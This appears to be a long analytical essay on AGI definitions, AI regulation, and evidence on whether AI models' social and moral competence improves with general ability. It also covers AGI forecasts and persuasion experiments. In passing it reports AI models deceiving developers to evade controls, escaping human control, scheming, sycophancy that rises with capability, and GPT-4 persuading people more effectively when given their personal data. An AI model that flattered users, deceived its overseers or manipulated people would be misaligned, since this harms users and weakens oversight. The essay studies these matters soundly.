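Under SB 53, theft includes obtaining property by false pretences. Legg and Hutter's measure gave a hypothetical swindler the same score as a nurse. A machine like that swindler could fall under SB 53, but only if it worked without meaningful human oversight and took more than $1 billion in one incident. Swinging an election would not count unless it led to deaths, injuries or loss of property on the required scale.

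SB 53 addresses conduct more clearly than a simple list of abilities would, because it compares what a system does with human crimes. Developers must also report incidents in which a model deceives them to evade their controls, if this happens outside a test meant to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The law selects models by computing power and defines the danger by a list of harmful acts and uses. Its mention of generality matters less, since a highly general model can still fall below the threshold of 10^26 operations.

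### Bills about superintelligence

A bill that US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would regulate superintelligence by name. It defines superintelligence as an AI system that has, or could easily acquire, three characteristics. First, the system can work independently for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives. Second, it matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in most domains, including decision-making, learning and adapting. Third, it could change itself in ways that plausibly escape human control and pose unprecedented risks to humanity.

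This definition does rest on a concept of general intelligence, and it has the same gaps as some definitions of AGI. It doesn't specify which humans to compare a system with, or how to count domains. If mathematics, chemistry and programming count as three domains and dealing with people counts as one, a system could qualify with very little social skill. The same system would be less likely to qualify if teaching, negotiation and care were separate domains.

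The last characteristic makes the definition unusual, because a system must be potentially dangerous to count as superintelligent under this bill. A machine that surpassed people in every field but could not escape control would not qualify. That suits a law about danger, but a regulator who first needed to establish how capable a system was could end up arguing about whether it was controllable.

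The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw both AI that fits the general concept of superintelligence and systems with certain listed "precursor" traits. Congress has passed neither bill.

### The instruments side by side

| Instrument | Trigger | Place of social skill | Place of conduct or values |
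|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy, version 3.4 | List of dangerous abilities, and how far people rely on the system | Subterfuge; no threshold for persuasion | Evidence that a model won't deceive, manipulate or sabotage |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | List of dangerous abilities | Persuasion removed in 2025; deceiving people into giving access remains under study | "Human values" and following instructions, as possible evidence of safety |
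| Google's framework, version 3.1 | List of dangerous abilities | Exploratory threshold for manipulation; stealth | Propensities affect whether Google accepts the risk |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | List of threats, with yellow and red lines | Persuasion, deception and collusion | Scheming is an area of its own |
| China's rules for generative AI | Influence on public opinion or power to mobilise people | Influence is the trigger for an assessment | "Core socialist values" |
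| EU AI Act | Generality, then 10^25 operations as a stand-in for advanced ability | Counts towards breadth; not named | Left to the code of practice |
| EU code of practice | The Act's category of systemic risk, then a list of dangers | Harmful manipulation is one of four named risks | Propensities such as lawlessness and bias |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations, then a list of harmful acts and uses | Fraud and extortion, if the harm is large enough | Acts that would be crimes; deceiving the developer |
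| Hawley and Blumenthal's bill (not law) | Human-level performance in most domains, with autonomy and potential escape from control | Not named | Potential to escape control is part of the definition |
| Sanders and Casar's bill (not law) | Superintelligence, or listed precursor traits | Depends on the traits | A ban, whatever the system's values |

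## Do social and moral abilities improve along with the rest?

A definition of AGI can leave out an ability without losing much information if something else on its list predicts that ability. Among Spearman's pupils, marks in classics and French correlated at 0.83, so classics marks accounted for 69% of the variance in French marks (0.83 squared). Maths and music correlated at 0.51, so maths marks accounted for only 26% of the variance in music marks. Testing social and moral abilities separately adds little if their scores follow general ability in AI models as closely as French followed classics, but a definition that omits them loses a lot if the link is only as strong as the one between maths and music.

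As models improve in general, they get better at understanding people and at recognising the approved moral answer, but so far there is much less evidence that they also behave better.

### A general factor in AI models

Spearman's method also works on AI, with models in place of pupils and benchmarks in place of school subjects. In 2024, Ilić and Gignac applied it to 591 models and 12 benchmarks. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), they found a general factor that accounted for 65.6% of the differences in scores, more than *g* usually does in people. They thought the factor reflected achievement more than intelligence, because the models seemed to draw on acquired knowledge and showed little sign of fluid reasoning.

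More recent data suggest the same. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75% of the differences among 156 models on ten benchmarks.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) asked whether the factor changes over time. The data covered 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but more than half of the scores were missing. Only four benchmarks, on general knowledge, school maths, competition maths and programming, had enough results to compare periods. For each period, Krakauer calculated the first component, the weighted total of the scores that best separates the models.

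| Period | Models | Differences explained by the first component |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer thinks models began to specialise once companies trained some of them to reason at length. That may be true, but the samples are tiny. Four models can differ in at most three independent ways, so the first component must explain at least a third of the differences even if the benchmarks have nothing in common. Replacing one model could change the figure a lot, and Krakauer calls the results provisional.

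When Krakauer pooled 22 models from all periods, the first component explained 93% of the variance. That figure is probably too high, because later models are better than early ones at everything. After Krakauer removed the trend over time, the first component still explained 81%.

So the general factor is real, at least as a summary of scores, but its cause is less clear. Models learn from much the same text, and companies train them with the same benchmarks in mind, so the scores could rise together without any single underlying ability. More importantly, none of these studies used a set of benchmarks built around social or moral conduct. We can't tell from a factor calculated from maths, science and programming whether models that are good at those things are also honest or considerate.

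### Safety scores that follow ability

Finding that out requires adding such tests and calculating the correlations. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did this for a range of safety benchmarks in *Safetywashing*, their word for presenting an improvement in ability as an improvement in safety.

They reduced the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks to one capability score per model, then compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A higher safety score always means better behaviour. A correlation of −1 would mean that one ranking is the reverse of the other.

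| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Not repeating common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally, for instance in loan decisions | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Not favouring stereotypes | 0.29 |
| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Not filling gaps in a story with stereotypes | −0.37 |
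| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the answer a user prefers | −0.67 |

The maths sections of the two main American college entrance tests also correlate at about 0.82, so ETHICS scores tracked general ability about as closely as scores on one maths test track scores on the other. A developer could therefore raise a model's ETHICS score just by making the model more capable. But more capable models did worse on sycophancy, as they more often told users what they wanted to hear.

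Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge tend to measure capability, while tests of propensities may not. They warn against relying on that rule without checking each benchmark. A low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good, since a test with random scores would have one too.

The models in this study are long out of date, and greater capability doesn't force a model to flatter people. A company could reverse the correlation by training its best model to disagree with users more often. But the result shows that a model's conduct doesn't necessarily improve when its ability does.

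### Moral reasoning

ETHICS mostly checks whether a model gives the accepted verdict. *MoReBench* (2025) evaluates the model's reasoning instead. For this test, 53 people with expertise in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether an AI research agent should bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children. Another AI model then checked how many of the criteria each model's reasoning met.

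Among 14 models, moral reasoning had almost no correlation with maths, programming, general reasoning or popularity with users (correlations ranged from −0.25 to 0.22). The models met about four-fifths of the criteria for avoiding harmful advice, but fewer than half of those for logically weighing considerations against each other.

The apparent contradiction with the ETHICS result may not be real, because with only 14 models, a measured correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true one anywhere between about −0.4 and 0.7. The 14 were also all fairly recent reasoning models, whereas Ren and colleagues' 26 included some very weak ones, and a correlation is harder to detect among models of similar ability. Smaller models often beat larger ones from the same company, perhaps because they wrote out more of their steps and so met more criteria. When the researchers adjusted for response length,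 the largest model came first in four of the five model families, but the correlations with other benchmarks remained negligible.

Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, objected that the philosophers and the models had done different tasks, because the philosophers had listed everything a good analysis should consider while the models had written a single answer. Zhu and Lazar asked models to write lists of criteria too, and measured how much of the philosophers' lists the models' lists covered in 100 dilemmas.

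| Model | Coverage of the philosophers' criteria | Score for a single open answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89% | 71% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88% | 68% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 72% |
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 86% | 54% |
| Mistral 7B | 86% | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83% | 58% |
| LLaMA 3.2 3B | 81% | 54% |

Zhu and Lazar conclude that models are much better at moral reasoning than *MoReBench* suggested. They found that 44% of the human-written criteria were less general than the benchmark's own rule required, and that rewriting those criteria raised models' scores by 18 points on average.

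The last four models in the table are small and old, yet their lists were nearly as complete as those of the leading models. On the open answers, the leading models scored higher by about ten points or more. Knowing which considerations matter seems to require little general ability, while putting them together into an answer seems to require more. The small models' scores in the first column may be too high, though, because a long enough list will cover many points by luck, and an AI judge decided what counted as covered.

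### Understanding other people

The link with general ability is clearer for theory of mind. In 2024, GPT-4 scored about 10% below people on a test called ToMBench, according to *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026). *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) has since tested 22 models on 46 kinds of task adapted mostly from psychology. Models from 2023 such as Llama 2 got 45% to 55% right, while GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, from late 2025, got more than 80%. Within a model family, larger models did better than smaller ones released at the same time.

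The improvement was uneven. On questions about emotions, desires and indirect remarks, most scores were between 80% and 95%. On questions about what another person can perceive, the median score was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The models had to reply with a single letter without working through the problem first, which may have hurt them most on the perception questions. GPT-5.1 drafted many of the questions, which could have given it an advantage even though people checked them.

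Theory-of-mind scores can depend heavily on the test and on training. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a harder test, ExploreToM, on which GPT-4o did only slightly better than chance. Training models on similar material raised their accuracy by about 27 percentage points. Chollet's objection to judging intelligence by skill applies here, because practice on a particular kind of question can raise a model's score without much improving its understanding of people.

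*NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of social abilities, including knowledge of norms and responsibilities. For each of 137 situations set in China, test-takers ranked three possible responses from best to worst. Five leading models matched the experts' full ranking 75% of the time on average, compared with 70% for 14 Chinese adults with at least an undergraduate education. The models were weak in communication, especially in handling conversations with several turns, non-verbal signals and coordination with the other person.

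That puts the best models roughly level with educated adults on this kind of question, but it doesn't show that they are more socially intelligent. The answer key records what experts consider best, so someone who handles people well but disagrees with the experts loses marks. Choosing the best of three replies is also easier than thinking of a good one.

### From understanding to acting

Models do less well when they have to produce the reply themselves. *SI-Bench* (2025) uses real conversations between people and scores a model's reasoning about a situation separately from its reply. Some leading models reasoned better than a human expert, but their replies were worse.

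*Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in 15 models. In one of its 5,702 scenarios, Alex, who has left a company and started a successful business, meets Jamie, a former colleague whose department is facing cuts. The model plays Alex, first writing down what both characters think and feel, and then what Alex says next. Human judges compared the responses of two models at a time and explained their preferences. Six of the ten most common themes in their comments concerned behaviour, such as repairing a relationship or bringing a matter to a conclusion. Most of these comments were negative.

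Wang and colleagues conclude that social intelligence is "largely orthogonal" to problem-solving, meaning that the two have little to do with each other. They point to pairs of models that perform about equally well on science and programming but differ considerably in *Social Arena*. Such pairs show that general ability doesn't fully determine social skill, but the two could still be related. The rest of the ranking suggests that they are, since smaller models came last.

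The judges also saw only one reply at a time, so they had to guess whether Alex's remark would help the friendship. A model that makes one tactful remark may still handle the rest of the conversation badly, so a single reply is limited evidence about cooperation or care.

### Right answers and right reasons

Whether a model answers for admirable reasons hardly matters when it solves an equation, but it matters more when the question is moral. In a roadmap published in *Nature* in 2026, Haas, Bridgers, Manzini and colleagues, some of them at Google DeepMind, distinguish moral competence from moral performance, which is giving acceptable answers for whatever reason. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) explains what Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem, which is that a model may imitate the form of moral reasoning without any stable commitments behind it.

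The philosopher Joshua May, a co-author, told his university's news site, UAB Reporter (2026), that many people prefer an AI's ethical reasoning to that of the *New York Times*' ethics columnist. May regards this as evidence of performance only. Models' training data includes the standard moral dilemmas and commentary on them, so testers need unfamiliar dilemmas. May and his co-authors suggest a case involving artificial insemination in which a father becomes his own half-brother.

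They would also change details of a dilemma and see how the answer changes. Planning a surprise party can justify lying to one's spouse, so adding that detail should change the answer, while moving the lie from Monday to Tuesday should not. Models have failed even simpler checks, sometimes giving opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple-choice or open-ended.

Recent results on how irrelevant details affect models' moral responses seem to conflict. Zhu and Lazar cite research from 2026 in which incidental emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) reports a more optimistic result for eight models, in which irrelevant changes affected how many moral considerations the models listed but barely affected their content. Both results could be correct, because a model can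 notice the same considerations each time and still weigh them differently.

Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, divide moral competence into five parts: noticing morally relevant features, weighing them, giving reasons, reaching a coherent judgement and recognising when information is missing. Recognising missing information matters outside the laboratory, where the relevant facts don't come already summarised. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, criticise existing tests for mainly checking whether a model's judgement matches a human one.

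Some philosophers would go further and deny that a language model can have moral competence at all. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that current models lack it if the term requires motivation and concern for others. But a tester can observe whether a model responds to the right features of a situation without settling that argument.

### Stated judgements and conduct

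Even excellent reasoning doesn't guarantee good conduct, and Ren and colleagues' results allow a rough check of the link between them. ETHICS correlated with capability at 0.82 and MACHIAVELLI at −0.50. Two correlations with the same third measure limit how strongly the first two measures can correlate with each other. If *a* and *b* are the known correlations, the unknown one can be at most:

*ab* + √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²))

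With these figures, the result is about 0.08 if the same models took both tests. So in that group, the models that were better at recognising moral norms did not behave noticeably better in the games, and may have behaved worse. However, the models differed little in MACHIAVELLI, and a model may treat an adventure game as fiction in which it is fine to play a villain.

*MoReBench* gives a smaller example with newer models. The quality of a model's reasoning correlated with the quality of its final answer at 0.21, or 0.47 after adjustment for length. With so few models, neither correlation is reliably different from zero. Since a final answer is only words, the gap between reasoning and action could be wider.

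### Whose moral judgements?

All of these scores depend on an answer key written by people from particular cultures. In *Which Humans?* (2023), Mohammad Atari and colleagues compared the answers of OpenAI's GPT to the World Values Survey with those of people around the world. The more a country differed culturally from the United States, the less its people's answers resembled the model's, with a correlation of about −0.7. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* describes a similar result for Delphi, an early model trained to make moral judgements. Delphi's principles fitted liberal Western views, which put autonomy ahead of community and divinity.

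Those models have since been superseded, but Zhu and Lazar cite a 2026 study that still finds gaps between the values models express and the values people express.

The tests have a similar skew. About 83% of the experts who wrote the criteria for *MoReBench* came from the United States, the United Kingdom or Canada. In a companion test, models must reason according to the moral theories of Kant, Bentham, Aristotle, Scanlon and Gauthier. On average, they scored about 65% on Kant's and Bentham's theories and 57% on Gauthier's. None of the five theories is African or Asian, so the test can't measure how well a model would reason from ubuntu, for example.

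*NICE* and *CogToM* come from Chinese institutions and offer some balance. Tong and colleagues found little difference between the Chinese and English versions of their test. But they translated the English stories from the Chinese ones, so the result is better evidence that models understand both languages than that they understand both societies.

A more capable model could score higher on a test of moral judgment whichever answers the test's writers considered correct. Suppose a test asks whether a man with a good job must pay his cousin's school fees, and the answer key marks "no" as correct. A more capable model is more likely to predict that the test's writers hold this view, so its score rises. If the key had instead been written by villagers who believe he must pay, a more capable model might predict their answer too, and its score would again rise.

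That would be an improvement in social knowledge, but it wouldn't show what advice the model gives a man who doesn't say where he lives. Haas and colleagues suggest a global effort to develop moral tests for particular cultures. These tests would need to cover both the model's default advice and its ability to predict what each community approves of.

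## Does the choice of concept change forecasts of AGI?

Two forecasts of AGI made in 2026 were 20 years apart, but they were for different events. In the spring, the median AI expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expected AGI in 2050. In July, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, expected the first "general AI system" in November 2030.

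### What has to happen

Metaculus has an easier and a harder question about general AI. The easier one, Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), had a median forecast of September 2027. To qualify, a single system must imitate a person in a text conversation, work out what the pronouns in ambiguous sentences refer to, do well on the maths section of an American college entrance test and learn an old video game, Montezuma's Revenge.

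The harder one is Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020). The prediction market Manifold has a copy, Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, which lists four things that one system must be able to do:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and sound with the system and with people, and try hard to expose the machine
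- assemble a detailed model Ferrari from written instructions, given a suitable robot body
- answer exam questions in many subjects, with an average accuracy of 90%
- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt

The Turing test requires an unusual kind of social skill, because the system has to convince people that it is human. A judge could expose a well-behaved system by asking for something its developer has trained it to refuse. Legg and Hutter's measure has a similar flaw. It scores agents by the reward they obtain, so a nurse who declines to rob a patient loses points if the robbery would earn a reward.

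The exam questions, some of which test moral judgement, come from a set covering 57 subjects that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020, five years before their definition of AGI. One subject, "moral scenarios", involves spotting behaviour that is clearly wrong by "ordinary moral standards in the US as of 2020". Manifold's copy requires at least 75% in every subject as well as the 90% average, so a system that failed moral scenarios could not qualify. But by February 2026, Metaculus required only the average, according to the wording preserved in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question*. A system could score zero on moral scenarios and still pass if it averaged 91.6% on the other 56 subjects (90 × 57 / 56).

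That change probably made little difference to the forecast, because leading models already do well on such exams. The Turing test and the model car are more likely to delay the date. It is also unclear how many forecasters read the criteria closely before answering.

The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI by performance in occupations rather than by a list of tests. The system must be commercial and outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. It must therefore do the work of teachers, counsellors and mediators as well as that of programmers, which requires far more social skill than passing a Turing test. The definition ensures moral competence less reliably, because a system can fail up to 10% of the tasks in each occupation.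 If a counsellor's job consisted of 50 tasks, a system could fail five of them, including deciding when a client's safety justifies breaking a confidence.

The Forecasting Research Institute's median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. The overall chance of AGI by 2050 is therefore about 40% (half of 80%). The experts' conditional probability reached 75% in 2065, so the overall chance would pass 50% in the late 2050s. The survey also asked when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be well after it arrives. The institute had to revise an earlier report from the same panel because of an error involving a question that asked respondents to predict other people's views.

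Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026), in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, forecast a narrower milestone, the "automated coder", which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. An AI could reach this milestone with little understanding of people outside the office. Kokotajlo's median forecast for it moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

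An older survey shows how much the wording alone can matter. In 2023, the research project AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. One group gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, while another gave even odds that machines could take over every occupation by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the second event should come no later than the first. But the second group had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and retail salesperson, which may have reminded them of parts of the work that the word "task" does not bring to mind.

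| Forecast | Median | Social or moral competence required |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder (Kokotajlo, April 2026) | Mid-2028 | Very little |
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus, July 2026) | September 2027 | Imitating a person in conversation |
| General AI (Metaculus, July 2026) | November 2030 | Imitating a person under hostile questioning; a few exam questions on morality |
| AGI (Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026) | 2050 for experts, 2047 for superforecasters, if it arrives before 2100 | Whatever non-physical paid work requires |
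| Every task (AI Impacts, 2023) | 2047 | Whatever tasks require |
| Every occupation (AI Impacts, 2023) | 2116 | Whatever paid work requires |

The forecasts with the broadest social requirements tend to be later, but the table can't show that those requirements are the reason. The institute's question also sets a higher standard of performance, limits cost and requires agreement, and different people answered it. None of these pairs of questions differ only in whether they include social or moral competence.

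The criteria also don't explain most of the movement over time. The Decoder reported in 2023 that the Metaculus median for general AI had moved from mid-2057 to October 2031 within a year. It was October 2033 in October 2025 and April 2033 the following February, before moving to November 2030. Forecasters were answering much the same question, but they changed their minds about the speed of progress enough to move the date by decades. The date may move again, since the Metaculus figures from July may not take account of the models released in September. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress. The general public had underestimated it, and so had superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, who underestimated it by more than AI experts did. This is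 a reason to think the superforecasters' date of 2047 is too late.

### Has AGI arrived?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, ended a briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Brockman personally thought OpenAI had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal announcement, he replied that the term no longer affected OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual concept, according to the Chinese business site Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) ("GPT-6 is already this strong, so why do we still refuse to call it AGI?").

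Three days later, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. He had already said so in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman proposed defining AGI as AI that could start a technology business and grow it to a value of $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). In September, Huang did not mention that standard. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, reports that the critic Gary Marcus wondered whether Huang had a financial incentive, since OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. An analyst told Roytburg that a billion-dollar company built by one person with an AI, or by an AI alone, was still hypothetical. Huxiu describes an AI-run shop in San Francisco that fell behind on its rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in its first four months.

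The AGI Society, which runs the field's oldest conference, pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI by NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang* (2026) that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a level of evidence. It therefore compared Astra with many tests that researchers had proposed. They include Turing's imitation game; the coffee test, in which a robot has to make coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen; and Nilsson's employment test, in which a machine has to do the jobs people do.

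Astra's results were uneven on the tests it had taken. It scored 97.6% on very hard mathematics problems, 72.6% on a test of using a computer and 41.4% on a test of automating office work. The AGI Society could cite only earlier GPT models' results for the imitation game, and nobody had directly tested Astra on some of the other proposed dimensions of intelligence. Because a missing result is neither a pass nor a fail, the comparison can't show whether Astra meets a definition that requires every test.

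The AGI Society also warned against combining the achievements of several systems. OpenAI had just disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, an internal model more capable than Astra had generated the proposed proof, and Astra had then formalised and checked it. The proposed proof is evidence of what OpenAI can build, but Astra didn't come up with it. Metaculus likewise requires one unified system to meet all four of its criteria. A credible statement from a developer can settle the question, but only if the developer says that the system meets the criteria. OpenAI's "Welcome to the AGI era" isn't a claim that its system meets them, including the one involving model cars.

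Others judged by different standards. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that AGI had arrived with language models, because mastering language opens up an unlimited range of tasks. Joscha Bach and Ben Goertzel both helped establish AGI as a research field. Bach expects a truly intelligent system to learn from far less text than today's models need, while Goertzel, who had been using Astra, thought it lacked a creative spark. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called the model impressive but expected trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, told Information Age that the word "general" probably means there will never be a single test for AGI.

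The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that by the standard of a well-educated adult "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". Halperin had spent three hours supervising a model while it moved playlists between music services, but that model was GPT-5.6, not Astra. Roytburg illustrates this standard with ten tasks that Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed, such as laughing at the right moments in a film and writing an Oscar-worthy screenplay. Few well-educated adults could write such a screenplay. Marcus and Brundage require only eight of the ten tasks, so a system could pass without knowing when to laugh at a film.

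These critics were concerned with creativity, efficient learning and reliability, and none objected that Astra lacked a sense of responsibility. Someone who thinks the choice of concept hardly matters can point out that people found plenty to argue about without bringing up responsibility. A critic of AGI definitions can answer that they already shared a narrow idea of intelligence. Huxiu notes that Chinese companies, whose models are catching up quickly, have taken no part in defining AGI. The dispute is consistent with both views because it doesn't show what a wider group of people would have said.

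Huxiu argues that the disagreement over whether AGI has arrived proves it hasn't, since nobody would still be arguing if a model had reached it. That would follow if everyone used the same definition, but people with different definitions could agree about everything Astra can do and still disagree about whether it is AGI. The argument works only for a question like the Forecasting Research Institute's, where agreement is part of what is being forecast.

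Some forecasts avoid the label "AGI". Halperin prefers to look at inflation-adjusted interest rates, which, as a rule of thumb, rise by about one percentage point for each extra point of expected economic growth. If investors expected AI to raise growth by ten points, these rates should be near 10%. They have risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra added little to the rise. Other things affect rates too, so they are only a rough guide.

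### Adding an eleventh domain to GPT-5's score

Under the 2025 definition by Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 57% across ten equally weighted domains. We can calculate how much adding a social and moral domain would change that score, but only as an illustration. Nobody has scored GPT-5 on a combined social and moral domain, and it is an old model, though the newest that Hendrycks and colleagues list on their site.

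If the new domain has weight *w* and GPT-5 scores *s* on it, the new total is:

(1 − *w*) × 57 + *w* × *s*

With eleven equally weighted domains, *w* is 1/11. A designer could also give the new domain half the total weight, on the grounds that the villagers' ratings of Luo children had two underlying structures, one cognitive and one social-emotional, and that the two should count equally.

| GPT-5's score on the new domain | Total, eleven equal domains | Total, new domain worth half |
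|---|---|---|
| 0% | 51.8% | 28.5% |
| 50% | 56.4% | 53.5% |
| 57% | 57.0% | 57.0% |
| 100% | 60.9% | 78.5% |

If social and moral competence is added as a domain with the same weight as the others, GPT-5's total can fall by at most 5.2 points. In the 29 months between GPT-4 (March 2023) and GPT-5, the total rose from 27% to 57%, or about one point a month. A score of zero in the new domain would therefore set the total back by about five months. Giving the domain half the weight could set it back by more than two years, or move it forward by almost as much if the model did very well. Including social competence, as some critics want, wouldn't necessarily make AGI look further away.

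But these totals don't determine when AGI arrives, because Hendrycks and colleagues require full marks in every domain. AGI therefore arrives when a system gets full marks in the last domain. Suppose a system gets full marks in the original ten in 2029. Adding the social and moral domain would delay AGI by five years if the system didn't master that domain until 2034, but wouldn't change the date if the system had already mastered it by 2029.

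The same applies to probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that a system will master the ten domains by 2030. If such a system has a 95% chance of having mastered the eleventh too, the chance of AGI by 2030 is 57%. If it has only a 50% chance of having mastered the eleventh, the chance of AGI by 2030 is 30%.

### When one weakness decides

By contrast, a rule that accepts a high average can include social and moral competence without requiring it. Suppose AGI required an average of 90% over eleven equally weighted domains. A system with full marks in the original ten and zero in the social and moral domain would average 90.9% and qualify.

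In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, Fourati (2025) objects to ordinary averages, arguing that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain because human abilities depend on each other and a serious weakness in one limits the rest. A geometric average reflects this by multiplying the scores and taking a root, which is the square root when there are two domains. Scores of 90% and 40% have an ordinary average of 65% and a geometric average of 60%, while for scores of 100% and 0% the ordinary average is 50% and the geometric average is 0%.

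GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, so its geometric average is zero, with or without a social and moral domain. To avoid this, Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number and gets 16%. That figure depends heavily on the number chosen. With the published domain scores, counting the zero as a millionth of full marks gives 15%, and counting it as 1% gives 39%.

Fourati also calculates a range of averages, from the ordinary one to one that penalizes low scores even more than the geometric mean does, and then averages the results. This gives GPT-5 24% and GPT-4 7%. Fourati considers 24% more realistic than 57% because GPT-5 scored only 10% to 18% on the second version of the ARC puzzles. But a percentage of puzzles solved isn't comparable to a percentage of human ability, so the closeness of the two figures is weak evidence. Models have since scored above 90% on those puzzles.

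To show how much one weakness matters, Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for storing long-term memories and is otherwise identical. Its ordinary average rises from 57% to 60%, while its geometric average rises from zero to 54%. If a social and moral domain were added, the imaginary system's geometric average would be 55% with a score of 60% on that domain, 46% with a score of 10%, and zero with a score of zero.

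Fourati's reason for being strict applies better to memory than to morality. A system that can't retain what it learned yesterday will struggle with many kinds of work, but a lack of concern for others need not limit a system's other abilities, such as chemistry. Someone who wants moral competence to be decisive needs a different argument, for instance that people shouldn't call a system intelligent if it doesn't care about anyone.

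The success rate required to pass can matter as much as how scores are combined. According to Huxiu, GPT-6 could work independently for 12 hours if it needed to succeed only half the time, but for only 70 minutes, about a tenth as long, if it needed to succeed 80% of the time on the same type of work.

The pass rule therefore matters more than the weights, and it determines whether the list of abilities matters at all. If the rule lets strengths make up for weaknesses, social and moral competence can be on the list and barely affect the date. It could delay AGI by years under a rule that requires every ability, but only if systems acquire it last.

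Whether moral competence would be the last requirement for AGI to be met depends on what the test measures. Models already do well at recognising the approved moral answer, so a test of recognition would probably not delay AGI. A test of conduct might require a system to be honest with its users in 999 cases out of 1,000, including when it has no sign that anyone is checking. There is much less evidence that conduct improves with general ability, so a forecaster who accepted that definition would have good reason to forecast a later date for AGI. The definition would not change when systems that could do everything else arrive.

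## Does leaving out social and moral competence distort risk assessment?

Critics of narrow definitions of AGI suspect that safety assessors overlook dangers that come from how a system treats people. A gap in a safety assessment can let a company release a model that harms people. That makes it more serious than a change in the definition of AGI, which can move a forecast by years without making anyone more or less safe.

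### A test for distortion

Leaving out an ability or disposition distorts risk assessment if it causes assessors to miss a resulting harm, rank it too low or notice it late. The hard part is showing that the omission was the cause. Suppose a school hires a bus driver after a driving test, and the driver turns out to drink at work. If nobody asked about drinking, the omission explains the failure. But if the head ignored a former employer's warning about it, adding a question to the application form would not have helped.

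For each case, we need to know whether the harm was real, whether a threshold in force at the time would have caught it, and whether counting social or moral competence would have changed the decision. A failure can also have a more ordinary cause, such as a poor test or a threshold deliberately set high.

### Experiments on persuasion

Persuasion is a good test case for whether leaving out a social skill distorts risk assessment, because OpenAI stopped tracking it in April 2025 and researchers have since published several large experiments on it.

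In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people briefly debate either another person or GPT-4 online. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, education, politics and other personal details. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after. Compared with a human opponent who lacked these details, GPT-4 with them raised the odds of greater agreement by 81%. This means GPT-4 was the more persuasive of the two 64% of the time (1.81 / 2.81), leaving out ties. Without the details, its advantage could have been due to chance.

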